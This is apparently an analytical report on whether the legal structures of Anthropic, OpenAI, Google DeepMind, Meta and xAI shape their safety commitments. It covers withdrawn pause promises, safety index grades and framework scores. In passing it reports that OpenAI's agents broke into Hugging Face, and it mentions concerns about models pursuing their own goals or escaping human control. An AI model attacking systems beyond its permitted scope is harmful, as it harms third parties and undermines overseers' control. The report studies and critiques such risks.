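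The timing also counts against Anthropic. One threshold in its old policy was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, its new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

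A fair defence is that the old rule rewarded self-deception. If tests are ambiguous and declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means months without a new product, managers have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Later events fit this defence. The new policy has one threshold for AI research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. It might have been less frank if the announcement had required it to stop. But critics can also cite the announcement, because the company reached its most important threshold less than nine months after it removed the requirement to stop there.

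Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. Anthropic could also have promised a short pause, of perhaps six weeks, whenever a model crossed a threshold. It would have lost little ground, and its staff would have had time to check the safeguards. The obstacles it described were reasons not to promise an indefinite pause, but they didn't rule out every fixed-length pause.

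In return, the company now publishes reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also sets public safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and grades its own progress. It reached one goal, an automated system for finding holes in its biological safeguards, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Existing safeguards stayed in place. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by how little it adds to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These are real powers for trustees with no financial stake, but they cover how Anthropic describes a risk more than whether it takes one.

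A company can also be more careful than its written policy suggests. The February rewrite removed all references to cyberattacks, but in April Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was good at carrying them out.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also alleges that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and concludes that the company is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within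 a week. The signatories include people who want AI development to stop and, as *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out, people who want it to go as fast as possible.

The signatures are hard to interpret because the coalition is so broad. An accelerationist and a safety researcher presumably dislike Anthropic for different reasons, and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a competitor, xAI. The charge about pledges is correct in substance. The word "quietly" accurately describes the footnotes of 2024 and 2025, but not the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length.

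The closest thing to a reply came twelve days later, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He defends the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading developer shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of these practices made them choose Anthropic. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

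He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Shareholders evidently don't punish every delay, which is encouraging, but a delay that raises the share price is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety were expensive.

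Amodei also called for a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do something similar on its own. His position is consistent if the only problem with that promise was that rivals had not made it too. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's reasoning obliged it to push harder for regulation. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic instead lobbied to weaken safety bills.

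### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Such frameworks commonly included promises to halt development or release, which METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026 a review panel for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

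Google DeepMind and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, weakened their safety commitments, as did OpenAI, which is under a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which has a trust. It is harder to say which company weakened its commitments the most. Anthropic made the most explicit promise and gave up the most when it withdrew it. OpenAI is the only one of the four known to have stopped training because its framework required it. Google DeepMind and Meta have never had a safety mission that outsiders could hold them to, so their changes are less noticeable.

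Frameworks can also weaken together without anyone deciding to weaken them. Developers often judge a model by how much risk it adds to that from rivals' released models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that small increases can then go unnoticed and add up. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a risk 10% higher than its rival's last one. If the first model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the tenth release after it would have a 2.6% chance (1% times 1.1 to the tenth power). Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar, which could raise standards in the same way, but only if a competitor adopts better safeguards first.

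### What the order of events suggests

The timeline puts the main changes beside what else was happening. OpenAI's funding figures come from Claims Journal.

| Date | Change in safety commitments | Money, models and laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause at danger thresholds | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish similar frameworks within months |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI dissolves its superalignment team | |
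| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for reckless rivals | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion late in the year |
| January 2025 | | The US government revokes its AI safety requirements |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework; Anthropic narrows its security standard | Investors value OpenAI at $300 billion |
| November 2025 | OpenAI files a mission statement without "safely" | OpenAI has just restructured; SoftBank completes a $41 billion investment in December |
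| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Claude Opus 4.6 nears a threshold; OpenAI is seeking up to $90 billion |
| April–May 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains powers over risk reports; OpenAI publishes its narrower framework | Anthropic restricts Mythos; California and the EU now require published frameworks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and promises to update its framework | The Hugging Face attack was in July |
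| November 2026 | OpenAI adds safety cases and reviews; Anthropic delays training | Anthropic goes public; California sues OpenAI |

Funding rounds and rivals' model releases are so frequent that when a developer weakens a commitment soon after one, the timing is weak evidence that the event caused the change. If rivals release an important model about once a month at random times, any given change has a 63% chance of falling within a month after a release by chance.

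Changes in legal form are rarer, so they make a better test, but they explain little about why developers weakened or withdrew their promises to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise in the same month that its trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Google and Meta weakened theirs without changing their legal form. OpenAI's new mission wording fits its restructuring better. Investors clearly mattered there, because the $6.6 billion they provided in late 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not become a more conventional company. But OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team earlier, while the nonprofit still ran the business directly.

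Competition, together with models getting close to the thresholds, better fits what happened to the promises to pause. Developers made these promises when dangerous models were years away and gave them up as those models got closer. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts their argument that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so companies would discard the promises once they became inconvenient. They were right about Anthropic's promise to pause. The main exception is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which came a month after its own agents had attacked another company.

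## Safety records compared across developers

The two frontier developers with unusual legal structures have the best safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine AI companies and OpenAI second. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, came third, not far behind OpenAI. Meta and xAI did much worse.

### How the graders worked

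The Future of Life Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, six of them academics, then graded each company in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, zero for an F), averaged them within each of six domains, and then averaged the domain scores. In early December the institute still listed this edition as current.

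| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

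The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

The graders worked mostly from what companies chose to publish and could not check the companies' claims. They had little evidence on safety culture or how well each company protects its models from theft. No indicator directly measures how many staff or how much computing power a company gives to safety. These gaps seriously limit any test of Hansmann's theory, which predicts that a nonprofit will differ from its rivals mainly in work that outsiders can't see. The top three companies all got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, but their hidden work could still differ a great deal.

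OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were widely using the model before outsiders had finished checking it. But no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI may have been more open rather than less careful.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably decline both and still test its models well.

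### Credit for having a nonprofit or a trust

One of the four governance indicators measures whether a company's legal form contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore earn credit for their structures even if those structures have never changed a decision. Using that credit as evidence that the structures work would be circular.

The institute doesn't publish a score for each indicator, but we can estimate the results without the whole governance domain. OpenAI's average of 2.28 means its six domain scores total about 13.7. If the institute rounds domain grades down, as it seems to do with overall grades, OpenAI's C for governance is worth between 2.0 and 2.3, and its other five domains average about 2.3. The same method gives Anthropic about 2.6 and Google DeepMind about 2.0. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI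 shrinks by about a third, while OpenAI's lead over DeepMind stays at roughly 0.27.

Leaving out the domain also excludes whistleblower protection, which is a form of safety behaviour. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy, but legal form made no visible difference to the quality of companies' policies. The institute's staff, using both public and private disclosures, scored Anthropic's policy 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4.

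A developer's structure could still affect its remaining grades. For example, independent oversight counts toward the safety frameworks grade, and a grader who had just read about Anthropic's trust might have judged the rest of its record more favorably.

### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner check because it reports governance separately. It scores twelve companies' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies can score up to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Four parts count equally: how the company identifies risks, how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it uses, and how it governs its decisions.

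The scores were low, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have reached only 54%. The last column below leaves out governance and averages the other three parts.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
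| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Excluding the governance scores moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and cuts the two companies' average lead over Meta and Google DeepMind from 13 points to about 8. Governance therefore accounted for over a third of their apparent advantage. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% on governance for its board's safety committee and Anthropic 75% for having a trust outside the board.

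The South Korean internet company Naver also scored 90% for board oversight, but only 10% overall. A board can have formal final authority even when the company has made very few commitments for it to enforce.

The remaining 8 points are some evidence that developers with unusual structures promise more. They are weaker evidence about how those developers behave, since the study did not check whether companies kept their promises. It also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was written before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

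### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind tests its models in much the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, it tested whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The model reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the danger threshold. Google's evidence on biological risk included early results from an outside laboratory's study of whether AI helps people with practical lab work.

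According to the Future of Life Institute, Google changed its model after the last round of tests, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested. Google did describe the changes. The graders' larger complaint was that they could not tell who besides Google's executives could stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can do so.

The graders also saw a gap between the safety message of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's uncooperative stance on regulation. They criticised OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, for much the same thing. OpenAI opposed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and is connected to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Google's shareholders may therefore not explain its stance, and nonprofit control evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's lobbying will match its mission.

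Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. Its tests of Muse Spark, a model it released in 2026, indicated that without safeguards the model might pose a "high" chemical and biological risk. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and published a fuller safety framework. The graders noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. Meta's legal form had not changed, so new managers or outside pressure can improve a developer's conduct without a nonprofit or a trust.

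Meta still treats critics harshly. It obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about Meta or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. One grader also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety on its services. Google and OpenAI both face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, so harm to users does not closely match developers' legal form either.

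### xAI and its year as a benefit corporation

xAI has the weakest record of the five frontier developers. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests, although it had committed to share such results. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft safety framework had contained specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, no longer included them.

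By 2026 the graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had published some tests of Grok 4.1 but never stated how much risk they implied. One grader cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale and that people had used it to undress others in photographs. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the ranking. Some of that fall may reflect secrecy, because 2026 was the first time xAI had not answered the institute's survey.

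xAI was a PBC for only about 13 months, from April 2023 to May 2024. A comparison of its conduct before and after would be a useful test of the PBC label, but there is hardly any earlier record to use. The institute published its first safety index in November 2024, and xAI published its framework in 2025. The failures described above all came after xAI had dropped the status. Perhaps the label had restrained it, but it was also a new company with much less capable models.

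The episode is better evidence of how little outsiders can learn from the label. xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it stopped being one. The change became public that August. An employee who had joined because of the status could have worked there for 15 months without knowing xAI had dropped it.

Anthropic, also a PBC, has the best grades. If its structure explains its better conduct, the cause must be the trust or the founders' special share, since the PBC form did not produce similar conduct at xAI.

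### Who gave something up?

A company can earn much of its grade by publishing documents, which is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a product. The table therefore also lists actions that plausibly lost a developer money or time. For the three ordinary companies, it includes only information from the Index and the framework study.

| Developer | Legal form | Index score | Costly acts of restraint | Reason for caution |
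|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | Lost a Pentagon contract over limits on use; restricted Mythos; delayed training by at least six weeks | No sign that the trust overruled management |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | Paused training twice; scrapped the release of an Astra model | The pauses followed security failures |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | None recorded | Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below its danger thresholds |
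| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | None recorded | Muse Spark's safeguards may have delayed its release |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 0.65 | None recorded | No procedure connects its thresholds to release decisions |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is one of the clearest cases of a developer making a sacrifice for safety. In early 2026 the US military wanted to use Anthropic's model without restrictions. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal did not follow a recent accident, and losing the contract was a bigger sacrifice than a delay.

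The limits Anthropic defended still allowed dangerous uses. Later in the year, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, its chief executive, whether the company's model had played a part in a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The graders criticised Anthropic's military work even though the company had set limits on it.

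OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with unusual structures, made all the recorded sacrifices for safety, which fits the view that structure matters. But a developer can show restraint over a dangerous model only if it has one. Google's tests put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the thresholds in its framework, so the framework did not require a halt. With a more capable model, Google might have faced the same choice as OpenAI and Anthropic.

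Government orders complicate the count further. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Any sales lost to these orders are not evidence of the companies' own caution. Counting the days each company's best model was off the market would lump the Fable suspension together with Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Mythos. Even voluntary delays are harder to interpret after such orders, because a company that expects the government to step in has less to lose by acting first.

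### Why the ranking can't show what legal form does

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places among five frontier developers. A random ranking would put those two on top one time in ten, so chance is hard to rule out, even though this was the best possible result for unusual structures. Including all nine graded companies lowers the figure to one in 36, but it adds Chinese companies working under different rules and smaller companies that may have less to spend on safety.

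Founders chose both the legal form and the safety policy, so comparing more companies would not remove selection bias. Suppose companies run by founders who worry about AI score 2.5 on safety, and companies run by other founders score 1.0, whatever their legal form. If all the worried founders set up a nonprofit or a trust and none of the others do, companies with those structures will score 1.5 points higher on average, even though the structures have no effect.

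Google DeepMind is the most useful case for separating the two. Like the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, its founders wanted protection from a single owner, but Google refused. DeepMind scores only 0.27 below OpenAI but 1.36 above xAI, which also belongs to an ordinary corporation. Most of the variation between these developers must therefore come from something other than whether a nonprofit or a trust has power over them.

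Factors other than the founders' values could explain the rest. Google has far more money than most developers and a long-established brand to protect. DeepMind also began as a research company, which may have made its staff more willing to publish test results. One such company is not enough to separate these influences.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret because some events affected all the developers. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, all five frontier developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks. A researcher who looked only at OpenAI might credit its new structure for an improvement that also happened at Meta.

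### OpenAI before and after October 2025

Comparing OpenAI with itself avoids some of these problems, because its history and most of its people stay the same. Its grade fell from C+ in December 2025, weeks after the restructuring, to C in July 2026. The drop is weak evidence of a decline under the looser structure, because OpenAI's July score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of another C+. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new grader had joined the panel.

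OpenAI's safety ranking rose before its legal structure changed. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind in the July 2025 edition. The nonprofit still managed OpenAI's business directly at that point, as it had when OpenAI ranked lower.

Events after the Index's cut-off date provide mixed evidence. Under the new structure, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused training over safety for the first time. Its models were also far more capable than a year earlier, so it had more ways to cause harm and more occasions to pause training.

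It isn't clear whether OpenAI's restructuring should have made the company more or less careful. Removing the profit cap gave investors a stronger reason to want growth, but the new agreements also gave directors a strict duty on safety and brought regular meetings with two attorneys general. Since the restructuring could explain a change in either direction, a comparison of safety records can't test the effect of the structure as a whole.

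### How well each explanation fits

The top two places and the recorded sacrifices are what we would expect if legal form changes conduct. The advantage in written promises also remains when the governance items are excluded. The similarity between OpenAI's and DeepMind's records fits less well, as does Meta's improvement without a change in legal form. The best direct evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally asked for two delays.

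The founders' values can explain why DeepMind resembles OpenAI more than it resembles xAI, and why two companies that were both once PBCs are at opposite ends of the table. But founders' stated values don't explain Elon Musk's record well. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, yet xAI has the lowest score of the five. We could infer from xAI's conduct that he cared less about safety than he claimed, but then we couldn't use his values to explain that conduct.

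Competition best explains the changes that the companies had in common. Besides weakening their promises to pause, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of DeepMind expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms others could verify.

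Competition alone does not explain why the companies remain so different. Anthropic gave up a military contract to keep its limits, while xAI is committed to supplying the military "without ideological constraints". Their overall scores differ by two grade points. Competition may lead companies to abandon promises that would delay them for months, but still leave them free to choose how much to test, what to publish and which customers to refuse. If so, legal form and the founders' values would have the most influence over decisions that do not threaten a company's competitive position.
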